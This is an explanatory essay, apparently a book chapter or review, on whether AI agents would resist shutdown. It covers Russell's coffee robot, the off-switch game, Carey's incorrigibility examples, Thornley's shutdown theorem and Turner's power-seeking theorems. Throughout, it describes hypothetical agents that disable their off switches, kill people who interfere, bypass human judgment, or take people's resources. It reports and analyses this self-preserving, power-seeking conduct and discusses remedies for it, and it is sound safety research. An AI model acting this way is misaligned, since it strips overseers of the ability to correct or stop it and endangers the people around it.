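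The best defence of the drives is that most of them don't depend on the theorem. They depend on whether an agent has consistent preferences about the drive in question. A robot with no preference between running for a long or a short time wouldn't give anything up to stay on, which is why Thornley has proposed deliberately building this gap into AI systems. But gaps or inconsistencies in other preferences would make little difference. A robot with circular preferences among chess openings could still prefer playing to not playing, foresee that it can't play once it is off, and so have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

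## Russell's coffee robot and the off switch

Omohundro's chess robot would miss thousands of future games if it shut down. Stuart Russell argues that even a robot with a ten-minute job has a reason to avoid being switched off. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), he imagines a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. It will fail if somebody switches it off on the way, so it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. Russell sums this up as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" in workshop slides from the Future of Life Institute (2017).

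Unlike the paperclip maximizer, the coffee robot has a goal it can complete, delivering one cup, and it isn't far more capable than people. The argument only requires it to foresee that it can't deliver the coffee while it is off. But like the paperclip maximizer, it values nothing except its goal. In GoTranscript's *Stuart Russell on AI's Future*, Russell points out that someone who asks a person for coffee doesn't mean it to be that person's life's mission, worth killing everyone else in Starbucks for. A machine whose only objective is coffee has no such background understanding to limit what it does.

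Suppose a delivered cup is worth 1 to the robot, and there is a 1% chance that somebody will switch it off before it gets back. If it does nothing, its expected utility is 0.99. If it can disable the switch without endangering the delivery, its expected utility is 1, so it should. But if tampering with the switch carries a 2% risk of spilling the coffee, its expected utility is 0.98, so it should leave the switch alone. Staying in operation is therefore useful even for a very small goal, which supports claim (a), but claim (b) again depends on how much resistance interferes with the goal.

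### The argument with LeCun

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, had long said that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell told *Vanity Fair* that this was "simply and mathematically false". In September 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador explained their position in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American.

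Zador and LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our own evolution. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals gain status and have offspring. But intelligence doesn't produce the drive, "any more than horns do". Orangutans are very intelligent and live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males of both species sometimes fight over mates. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. In their view, AI systems needn't have a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

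LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and Russell and others replied in a thread that a LessWrong user copied into *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell replied with a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model that specifies the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each action's outcomes. The agent gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human in the model might switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best plan includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the human interferes. Russell stressed that he had not given the agent any hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

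Zador objected that killing people is risky because people retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot could protect its switch in other ways, such as with a force field. He is right that the button in Russell's model is unrealistic because it has no drawbacks. But Russell was only trying to show where the motive could come from, and he replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to prevent.

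LeCun accepted the logic but thought it irrelevant to anything sensible people would build. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, he said, it no longer has a reason to protect itself. Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and rather incompetent not to include a way to add more later. If the safeguards failed, people could attack the machine physically or build a second one specialized in defeating it. He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, although carmakers fit brakes.

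LeCun's point about the delivered coffee is correct for a robot whose only goal is to deliver one cup. A household robot would probably aim to carry out whatever orders it receives, which would give it a reason to keep running so it can carry out tomorrow's. LeCun also said that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones, which he thought explained why orangutans don't seek to dominate. Instrumental goals may be weaker in animals, and perhaps in trained machines, but not in an agent that maximizes expected utility. If shutdown would certainly prevent such an agent from delivering the coffee, it values avoiding shutdown exactly as much as delivering the coffee.

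Russell doubted that designers would get the safeguards right. When asked why anyone would build machines that don't share our values, he answered that people do it all the time. LeCun gave an example when he said that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said this proved that a company could put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun called the story unremarkable, because Facebook had noticed the bad effects and changed the objective.

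Both readings are fair, but Facebook's engineers could change the objective because their ranking software could neither predict nor prevent the change. LeCun thought machines would be easier to correct than people, since engineers can rewrite a machine's objective directly. But a capable agent would have a reason to protect its objective, as Omohundro's chess robot did, so LeCun's remedy works only if the machine doesn't prevent it. LeCun was also unworried because almost no AI system in 2019 was autonomous. Developers trained systems in advance, and the systems then did their task without continuing to pursue the objective. That was an accurate description of the technology at the time, but it was only a reason to expect the problem later.

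Yoshua Bengio, another leading machine learning researcher, suggested that the two sides differed over how much risk to accept. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting machines' values right, he wrote, while Russell was not, because the remaining risk was existential. Bengio also liked Russell's idea of making a machine unsure of its objective. In February 2026 he went further, saying at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without having any goal, since goals could give them dangerous drives, according to *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), a blog post about his continuing debate with LeCun. A system with no goal would have no reason to stay on. But fetching coffee requires a machine that acts, and LeCun's 2019 answer was to give it an objective that is easy to revise.

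### The off-switch game

Russell and three colleagues had already published a way to give a machine a reason to accept correction. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a game between a robot and a person. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering some action, and moves first. It can

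- act at once, bypassing the person;
- switch itself off;
- tell the person what it plans to do, and wait.

If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. The person knows which value is correct.

| Robot's choice | Action is good (60%) | Action is bad (40%) | Expected utility |
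|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a person who always judges rightly | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best, because the person will stop the robot only when the action is bad. The robot gains 4 by waiting instead of acting, just as a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella gains from a perfect weather forecast. The robot leaves the switch alone without being instructed to, because the person's decision gives it useful information about whether the action is bad.

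This works only if the decision depends on whether the action is good. If lightning had a 50% chance of striking the robot whatever it was planning, waiting would cut the expected value from 2 to 1, and the robot would do better to act before the storm. Russell's original coffee robot treats a person at the switch like lightning, because it is already certain of coffee's value and learns nothing about it when the person presses the switch.

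People make mistakes, so suppose the person judges wrongly with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10e = 6 - 10e.$$

If the person makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, the expected value of waiting is 5, so the robot still waits. At 40% it is 2, the same as acting, and above 40% the robot should act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch.

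The robot's confidence matters as much as the person's errors. If it believes with probability $p$ that the action is good, where $p$ is above one half, then the gain from waiting is

$$(10p - 10e) - (20p - 10) = 10(1 - p - e).$$

So the robot waits only if $e$ is less than $1-p$, that is, if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot's best guess. A robot that is 60% sure will wait for someone who errs less than 40% of the time, while one that is 99% sure will wait only for someone who errs less than 1% of the time. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting even for a perfect judge, and any chance of human error gives it a reason to disable the switch.

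Uncertainty about the goal can therefore remove the robot's incentive to resist being switched off. But the incentive returns as the robot learns what the goal is, and a more capable robot will usually learn faster. This is a problem when the robot is more confident than it should be, which is also when an off switch is most useful. A robot that really is right 99% of the time would serve people better by ignoring their worse judgment.

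Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. It would keep asking permission for things it could safely do, and a completely uncertain robot couldn't tell which action to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, excess uncertainty made the robot less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. In slides from the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell answers that the request for coffee is itself evidence that the person values coffee more than the robot would have guessed. The robot can remain unsure about the value of the furniture, the cat and the neighbours as long as it leaves them as they are, which is usually safe because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves.

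The game also leaves out other ways for the robot to learn what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, find out what she wants, and then decide. In the example, that plan would be worth 6 if the robot could learn the answer with certainty by reading her messages, while waiting for a person with a 10% error rate is worth 5.

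### A mistake in the robot's values

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot is uncertain about the right things. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, works through what happens when a programmer's error makes this false. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game, in which a machine tries to satisfy preferences that it has to learn from a person.)

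In Carey's first game, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The risky action's value depends on the person's preferences, which only she knows, and the robot should learn it from her orders. But there is a 10% chance that somebody has written a plus sign instead of a minus sign in the robot's formula, so that it values the risky action at 2 or 54.

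The faulty robot is still uncertain about the person's preferences and may even learn them correctly, but this makes no difference because its formula rates the risky action as better in both cases. A shutdown command doesn't help, since the robot treats it as more information about her preferences and carries on. There is a 5% chance that the robot is faulty and her preferences make the action disastrous, which contributes an average loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. The other 95% of cases contribute an average gain of at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. She therefore expects a net loss whatever she orders, and would have done better without the robot.

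Carey then considers a robot hard-coded to shut down on command. The person can order the safe action and give the shutdown command if the robot does something else. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. This fails if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route on which the command doesn't work, because it will take that route. A robot's makers could reward it for shutting down, but with a large enough reward even a working robot would switch itself off and do nothing useful. They could instead make the reward equal to what the robot expects from carrying on, but then minor side effects would decide whether it can be shut down. The robot won't avoid the switch if doing so uses a little energy, but it will take the switch apart if it can use the parts for something else.

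Carey's objection seems to me the most serious one to relying on uncertainty alone, because people want an off switch mainly in case they have made a mistake they don't know about.

The robot would seldom need an off switch if its programmers had made no errors. Under Russell's principles, the machine may never become completely certain of human values, which would help if it also doubted whether its formula was right. Carey replies that no practical system can reason about every way it might be wrong. He recommends a small, simple shutdown module whose code engineers could check rigorously. The module would work even if the rest of the system were badly flawed, but the robot would still need a reason not to remove it.

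Smitha Milli and colleagues, including Russell, reached a compatible conclusion in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). A robot with a perfect model of the person can always do better than one that obeys blindly. Small errors in the model can remove this advantage, so Milli and colleagues advise designers to err on the side of obedience for now.

### When the person knows less than the robot

The robot may also have a reason to bypass a person who never makes mistakes. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show this with a robot that helps someone to delete files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The robot has a piece of code that suits one version or the other, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

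| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, she can't tell which code it has. She should refuse on version 1.0, because the average of +3 and −5 is negative, and agree on version 2.0. The average result is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. It rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4 if the robot runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code.

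Nothing sinister happens here, and she could solve the problem by telling the robot which version she has. But people often won't be able to tell a very capable system everything relevant, or to understand all the information it has. Garber and colleagues also found that in some games, two obvious remedies, giving the person more information or giving the robot less, make the robot defer less often.

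They assume, like Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that the robot loses nothing by asking. In the earlier example, a robot that is 60% sure should accept a loss of up to 4 to consult a perfect judge, but one that is 99% sure should accept a loss of only 0.1. A robot under time pressure might therefore stop asking long before it was certain.

Later work has made the conditions more exact. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of robot beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that with a fallible person, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave the switch alone. The 99% case shows that uncertainty isn't sufficient. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt prove that, under four conditions, a value-learning agent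 will shut down when it should. Two of these conditions are that the person never asks for shutdown needlessly and that the agent knows everything the person has observed.

### Other agents that accept shutdown

The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes uncertainty as one of three approaches. Another is indifference, in which designers adjust the rewards so that the agent has no incentive to cause or prevent its own shutdown. Carey tested this approach. The third is ignorance. Some learning algorithms, such as Q-learning, estimate the value of each action as if the agent will always be free to act optimally afterwards. Such an agent doesn't take shutdown into account, so it has no reason to break its off switch. But it also has no reason to avoid breaking the switch by accident, or to put the hot coffee down before somebody presses the switch.

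A designer could go further and make the agent want to shut down, for example by giving it negative rewards for everything except being off. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) calls such an agent fairly safe but not very useful, since it will switch itself off instead of working.

Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that it is hard to find a point between these extremes. In Thorstad's version, from *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent, including that it cares about what happens but not about whether it has tampered with the button. Given these assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

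Thornley's own proposal is to give the agent no preference between runs of different lengths. Such a coffee robot would prefer making two cups to one in an hour, and one cup to none in ten minutes, but would have no preference between making two cups in an hour and one in ten minutes. It would try to do well for as long as it ran. But if a flat battery also counts as the end of a run, the robot wouldn't go out of its way to recharge. Thorstad calls losses of performance like this a "safety tax", and argues that the designs researchers have proposed for the shutdown problem have a high one.

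He illustrates another possibility with his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when he asks. The dog would rather eat it, but being asked changes what it prefers. A robot might likewise prefer to keep working unless somebody tells it to stop. This deals with obedience better than evasion, since a dog that drops food on command may also learn to eat where its owner can't see. A robot that objected to tampering with its own switch would be safer, and Thornley's theorem wouldn't apply to it because it violates one of his assumptions.

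*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) tries to combine several of these ideas. It treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which a machine assists a person, and attaches a shutdown instruction to every action the person might want. The person's preferences about what the machine does and her preferences about shutdown must be independent of each other. "Incomplete preferences" have gaps like the one Thornley proposes. "Non-Archimedean" utilities allow one consideration to outrank any amount of another, so an order to stop could outweigh any number of cups of coffee.

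Thorstad thinks designers should find out how common resistance to shutdown is before they accept a large loss of performance to prevent it. He notes that clearer instructions removed most of the resistance in the best-known tests on language models. The coffee robot example can't show how common resistance is, because Russell stipulated that the robot's only goal is to fetch coffee.

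## Decision problems in which most goals favour keeping options open

Russell chose the coffee robot's goal himself, so his example can't show what share of possible goals would lead a machine to resist shutdown. In a small enough model world, a mathematician can consider all the possible goals and work out that share. Several researchers have proved theorems about such worlds, and in many of these worlds most goals do favour staying in operation. It is much less clear whether real machines will have goals like those in the models.

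### Taking resources in a model universe

One early attempt didn't count goals, but asked what an agent would do in places it doesn't care about. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide a universe into regions. The agent acts separately in each region, and some actions use up resources while others produce them. It has a utility for the final state $s_i$ of each region, and chooses the plan with the highest total:

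$$U = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + \dots + U_n(s_n).$$

Suppose people live in one of the regions. If the agent gets the same utility whatever happens there, it is indifferent to that region and can have only instrumental reasons to act in it.

In this model, extra resources never reduce what the agent can do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it gives back everything it uses and produces something extra. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually return more energy than it took to make them. Suppose the agent could carry out such a plan in the people's region, and the proceeds would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them. They prove that every optimal plan then takes resources from that region.

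An agent that cares a little about the people's region may still take its resources. If the agent would gain 10 units of utility elsewhere by taking them, and the region's best and worst states differ by only 3 units, it takes them. If the difference between those states is 12 units, the theorem no longer applies.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the result with a "Bit Universe", where each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and can spend a unit to flip another bit. Say the people's region is 1010, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in its favourite region, which is 0000. Using only that region, it can burn two bits to flip the other two, and end up with two 1s. If it burns all four of the people's bits instead, it can flip every bit in its favourite region and end up with four.

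Suppose the agent also wants 1s in the people's region, even more than in its own. It will turn 1010 into 1111, so people who liked 1010 still lose what they valued. This happens because the agent's goal rewards only 1s, but the general model also allows a goal that gives the highest utility to leaving the region as it is. An agent that cared enough about this would leave the region alone.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer people who expected AI to live peacefully alongside humans. The AI researcher Mark Waser had argued that cooperation and trade are themselves useful for most goals. In the model, the agent trades with people only while trading brings in more than taking. Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore think Waser is right only about machines that aren't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. The physicist Frank Tipler, like the commenter on Caplan's blog, had argued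 that powerful machines would find plenty of resources elsewhere and ignore us. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that the Earth's energy would still be worth taking. Each square metre of land receives around $10^7$ joules of sunlight a day, and its plants and other living matter hold around $10^8$ joules.

That answers Tipler well, but the reply to Waser depends on whether taking resources from people would gain the agent more than it used up. The agent in the model knows what every action will do, whereas a real agent would be taking a risk, as the Riemann machine would if it attempted a takeover. The theorem applies to an agent that can already take the resources at a net gain, so it can't show that an agent will reach that position.

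Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their theorems aren't difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. They also note that their agent stands outside its universe, so the model can represent self-preservation only crudely. The LessWrong discussion *I was surprised that the instrumental convergence hypothesis had been proven* includes a similar caution that someone still has to work out how sensitive the result is to changes in the model and how relevant the model is to reality.

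### Policies and power

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) focused mainly on self-preservation. They wanted to settle whether worries like Omohundro's come from imagining that machines are like people, as LeCun and Pinker had suggested. They used Markov decision processes, which are models made up of states, actions and probabilities. Russell had used the same kind of model in his argument with LeCun.

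A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. A goal is a reward function $R$, which gives every state a number. If a policy takes the agent through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on, its value is

$$R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1 and measures the agent's patience. At $\gamma = 0.5$, a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much as an immediate one, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ it counts 98% as much. An optimal policy is one with the highest possible value, averaged over any random choices the agent makes.

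Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which is a standard definition in philosophy. Someone with money can pursue most goals more easily, and someone in handcuffs can pursue few. To measure the power of a state $s$, they take a goal, find the value $V^*_R(s)$ of the best policy from there, and then average over many goals:

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big].$$

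The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in state $s$ and can't change that. The fraction at the front turns the total over all future steps into an average per step. Without it, the total would grow without limit as the agent became more patient.

Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state for ever, so its power, the reward it gets on average per step, is 1/2. An agent at a junction, from which it can move to any one of three permanent outcomes, gets the best of three random numbers. That averages 3/4, so the agent at the junction has more power than the one that has shut down.

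This definition assumes that the agent can always find the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that there is a policy by which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore also define a version for agents that know only some of their options. Power also depends on which goals go into the average, which can give odd results. If the only goal is to be off, the agent has the most power when it is off.

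### Counting the goals

The same junction gives a simple example of their main result. An agent can either switch itself off, or go on to the junction and choose freely between outcomes A, B and C. It is so patient that only the permanent outcome matters. Suppose its goal assigns the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, in some order, to being off, A, B and C. Being off has the highest value in six of the 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, so the agent should switch itself off in those six cases and go on to the junction in the other 18.

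The values needn't be whole numbers. If the four values come independently from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value, so three quarters of the goals favour going on. With 99 outcomes beyond the junction instead of three, 99% of the goals favour going on.

Most goals favour keeping options open only if the agent has some patience. If $\gamma = 0$, it compares only the reward for being off with the reward for being at the junction, and half the goals favour each.

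If a goal ranks being off as best, exchanging the value of being off with the value of A produces a goal that favours going on. Exchanging it with the value of B or C does the same, so each of the six goals that favour shutdown has three partners that favour going on. For the general proof, Turner and colleagues require that the agent's options after one action include a copy of its options after another, once some states are relabelled. Here, shutdown leads to one permanent outcome and the junction leads to three. In their own example, the agent chooses between two rooms with two final states each. It can stay in either state of the right-hand room but in only one state of the left-hand room, so the right-hand room's options include a copy of the left-hand room's options and more.

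Real environments often have this structure. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost sees only the "game over" screen from then on, while one who escapes can still reach thousands of situations. If the player is patient, most reward functions favour escaping, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

The count applies to other outcomes as well as shutdown. In the example, outcome A is also best for only a quarter of goals, so most agents avoid ending up there too. Turner and colleagues make this point about a robot that could stand idle in the middle of a room. Most goals don't favour staying on that spot for ever, but the robot can pass over it and move on. Shutdown is different because the robot can't leave it, so it has to avoid shutdown altogether to end up anywhere else.

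Most goals can also favour the less powerful state. Suppose one road leads to outcomes A, B and C, and a more direct one leads only to A and B. The first road gives the agent more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but the direct road is better for the two thirds of goals that favour A or B. Turner and colleagues use a similar example to show that seeking power can be a detour, so their theorem isn't true by definition.

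Keeping options open can also be harmless. For example, a robot crossing a room has a reason not to break a vase, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options.

### What "most" leaves out

Turner and colleagues define what "most" reward functions favour by taking a reward function, listing every way of rearranging its values among the states, and counting how many rearrangements favour each of two actions. Whatever reward function they start with, at least as many rearrangements favour the action that keeps more options open as favour the other.

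The vote gives every rearrangement equal weight, but designers don't. Suppose they try to build an agent that prefers to be off whenever it has the chance. They succeed with probability $w$, and otherwise the agent gets a goal at random. If there are $n$ outcomes beyond the junction, the probability that the agent avoids shutdown is

$$(1-w)\,\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

The table shows what happens when the designers succeed 90% of the time. Its second column uses random rewards between 0 and 1, as before.

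| Outcomes beyond the junction | Power at the junction | Share of random goals that favour going on | Chance of avoiding shutdown if $w$ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 75% | 7.5% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 99% | 9.9% |

Adding 96 outcomes barely changes the last column, because the designers' success rate matters far more than the number of options. The theorem still holds in all three rows, but the designers are aiming at shutdown. If their intentions were rearranged at random, they would usually be aiming at A or B instead, and the agent would usually go on.

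Turner and colleagues acknowledge this. They write that without other information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power. They add that we do have other information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though this may be hard to do.

Training could also push the share of goals that favour staying on above 18 in 24. People mostly build AI systems to complete tasks, which a system can't do once it has shut down. If training usually instils a desire to finish the task, being off may be the best outcome for far fewer than a quarter of the resulting goals.

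### Agents that don't choose perfectly

No real system follows an optimal policy in a complicated environment. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the argument also holds for decision-making methods that somebody can redirect by changing their settings.

They simplify Pac-Man to three endings, in which he dies, eats a cherry or eats an apple. Suppose his utilities are 10 for dying, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple, so he runs into a ghost. If the utility of dying is swapped with that of either fruit, he goes for that fruit instead. Each assignment of utilities that leads to death has two such partners that lead to survival, so at least twice as many assignments lead to survival as to death. In general, if each assignment that leads to one result has $n$ partners that lead to another, and no two assignments share a partner,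 at least $n$ times as many assignments lead to the second result as to the first.

An agent that *minimizes* its utility is just as easy to redirect, so it usually survives too. An agent that decides by a number from 1 to 6 and dies only on a 1 also usually survives. The theorem doesn't apply to a Pac-Man that runs into the ghost whatever its settings, because that agent can't be redirected.

The theorem also covers a Pac-Man who chooses an ending at random. He survives two times in three, even though he has no goals for survival to serve. Covering such cases makes the theorem very general but weakens its connection to instrumental convergence. The theorem shows that many kinds of chooser tend to end up in large sets of outcomes, whether or not they have reasons for their choices.

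Turner and Tadepalli argue that more capable training methods will be easier to redirect. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than in it, so most rewards based on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps favour leaving. But DQN, a learning method from 2015, couldn't find its way out of the first room whatever the reward, so it had no tendency to leave. Go-Explore, a later method that searches much better, can probably learn to reach whatever its trainers reward. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that real-world agents will go through a similar change, and that present systems seem safe partly because they can't yet carry out the plans that most goals would favour.

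This is one reason evidence from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones. It doesn't show which goals people will train the strong ones to have, because the count still covers all settings.

### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of DeepMind take training into account. They consider the set of all goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. This set may contain many goals, as in Yudkowsky's example of the smiling faces.

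In the game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level. Heading for the coin and heading for the end therefore earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then place a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and where none of the states it can reach occurred in training. If a goal fits the training and favours shutdown, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state the agent could keep returning to produces a goal that favours carrying on. The new goal fits the training equally well, because the rewards for the states seen in training are unchanged. If there are $n$ states the agent could keep returning to, at least $n$ out of every $n+1$ goals that fit the training favour avoiding shutdown. That is at least 75% with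 three such states and at least 99% with 99, just as at the junction.

They list six assumptions:

- the agent learns a goal;
- training picks this goal at random from those that fit;
- there are finitely many states and actions;
- no reward is negative;
- the agent is patient;
- it can't get back to any state it met in training.

The fourth matters because the agent in the model collects the reward for shutdown only once but can collect other rewards repeatedly. If the other rewards were all negative, continuing would only add to its losses, and shutdown would often be best.

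The random choice of goal is the hardest assumption to accept. Suppose trainers teach a robot to accept shutdown in a thousand different offices. In the model, its reward for shutdown in office 1,001 could still be anything, because it has never been there. A real learning system doesn't treat each new place as unrelated to the old ones, so the robot would probably carry over what it had learned. The formula with $w$ would then describe it better than $n/(n+1)$.

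Thorstad makes a similar argument about language models. He mentions an agent that learned to use keys to open chests, then kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. He thinks this is a danger for simple systems with narrow training, and that the range of possible mistakes shrinks as training covers more of the world. He asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons, although a model's answer to such a question is weak evidence of how it would act.

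Krakovna and Kramar make the worry more specific. Good behaviour in training can't by itself show that an agent will accept shutdown in a really new situation, so reassurance has to come from how the agent generalizes.

### Dividing up the outcomes

The counts also depend on how finely one divides the outcomes. Thorstad shows this with Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave the network.

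At the junction, three of the four outcomes required avoiding shutdown. If seven dream states replace the single off state, seven of the ten outcomes are in Dreamland, so 70% of random goals now favour entering it. With 297 dream states, the share rises to 99%.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two options. They can accept that most agents would choose Dreamland, in which case designers have an easy way to make agents safe. Or they can say that a sensible agent would see that the dream states are much the same and value them about equally. He finds the second answer more plausible, but it means giving up the method of counting states as if each had a separate value.

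I think the objection succeeds against the raw count. A defender could reply that the outcomes outside Dreamland differ in ways that are likely to matter for an agent's goals. An agent that wants paperclips, cured patients or digits of pi has no use for Dreamland, however many kinds of sheep it contains. But that reply depends on an assumption about what the agent's goals are likely to be.

The advantage of staying on can also disappear if goals concern everything that happens along the way, not just the final outcome. Suppose an agent makes three choices, each between a left and a right button. Pressing left first switches it off. Pressing right first keeps it on, and the next two presses lead to one of four outcomes. If only the final outcome matters, the agent is off in one outcome and on in four, so 80% of random goals favour staying on.

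Now suppose the goal gives a separate value to each complete sequence of presses. In a Markov decision process, an agent that is off formally still chooses actions, though they have no effect, so there are eight sequences. Because four begin with left and four with right, exactly half the random goals favour switching off.

Hardly anyone would build an AI to care which useless buttons it pressed, or a robot like Shah's that only wants to twitch. But people do care about how things happen, such as whether they kept a promise, and an AI might too. In a related case that Turner and Tadepalli describe from *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five possible moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. Most goals that reward where the player ends up favour climbing down, but four out of five goals that reward the first move itself favour a different move, and the player dies. Turner and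 Tadepalli regard systems that care only about their actions as less worrying but also less useful.

### Turner's second thoughts

In the 2021 paper, an intelligent agent is one that follows the best possible policy for its reward function. Turner later came to think this was a serious mistake. In reinforcement learning, the usual way to train such agents, reward is a signal that adjusts the network, making whatever it did before a high reward more likely in similar situations. The network may end up with all sorts of habits and aims, but reward needn't be one of those aims.

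A child whose parents praise her for practising the piano may come to love music, to want praise, or simply to sit down at the piano every day at four. Tricking her parents with a recording would be an optimal policy for getting praise, but it doesn't follow that she will do it.

Turner has since said that the 2021 paper makes this mistake very strongly, and the 2022 paper less so. He now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about making AI safe. He was reluctant to publicize the second paper because he thought the usual worries about "utility maximization" were subtly misguided and that the paper would encourage them. He still likes the mathematics, and thinks the second paper has some chance of applying to realistic systems. By September 2024 he was less pessimistic about the technical problem of aligning AI.

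His objection doesn't invalidate the proofs. A network that doesn't aim for reward may still have other aims, and different rewards would probably train it to have different ones. Turner and Tadepalli suggest this themselves but label it speculation. If they are right, trainers can redirect the network by changing the reward, and the theorem could apply. Predicting what the network will do would still require knowing which aims a given reward tends to produce.

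One defence of the theorems is that they shift the burden of proof. They show that in many environments people would have to build in something to stop a machine from preserving itself, at least if it chose its actions by their outcomes and its goals were otherwise arbitrary. LeCun, by contrast, had said that a machine would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. As the number of options grows, the chance of avoiding shutdown in the formula above approaches $1-w$, the chance that the designers fail. Anyone who expects machines to accept shutdown therefore needs a reason to think that designers will succeed, or that when they fail, the machine's goals won't resemble random draws.

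This seems a fair answer to LeCun, but it only partly shifts the burden of proof. The formula doesn't give the size of $w$, and training on human writing might make the failures very different from random draws.

### From avoiding shutdown to taking power

An agent that prefers to stay switched on does not necessarily threaten anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. An early draft of their paper presented something similar as a theorem, but the published version offers it only as an extrapolation. They also say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower other agents, and that they haven't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

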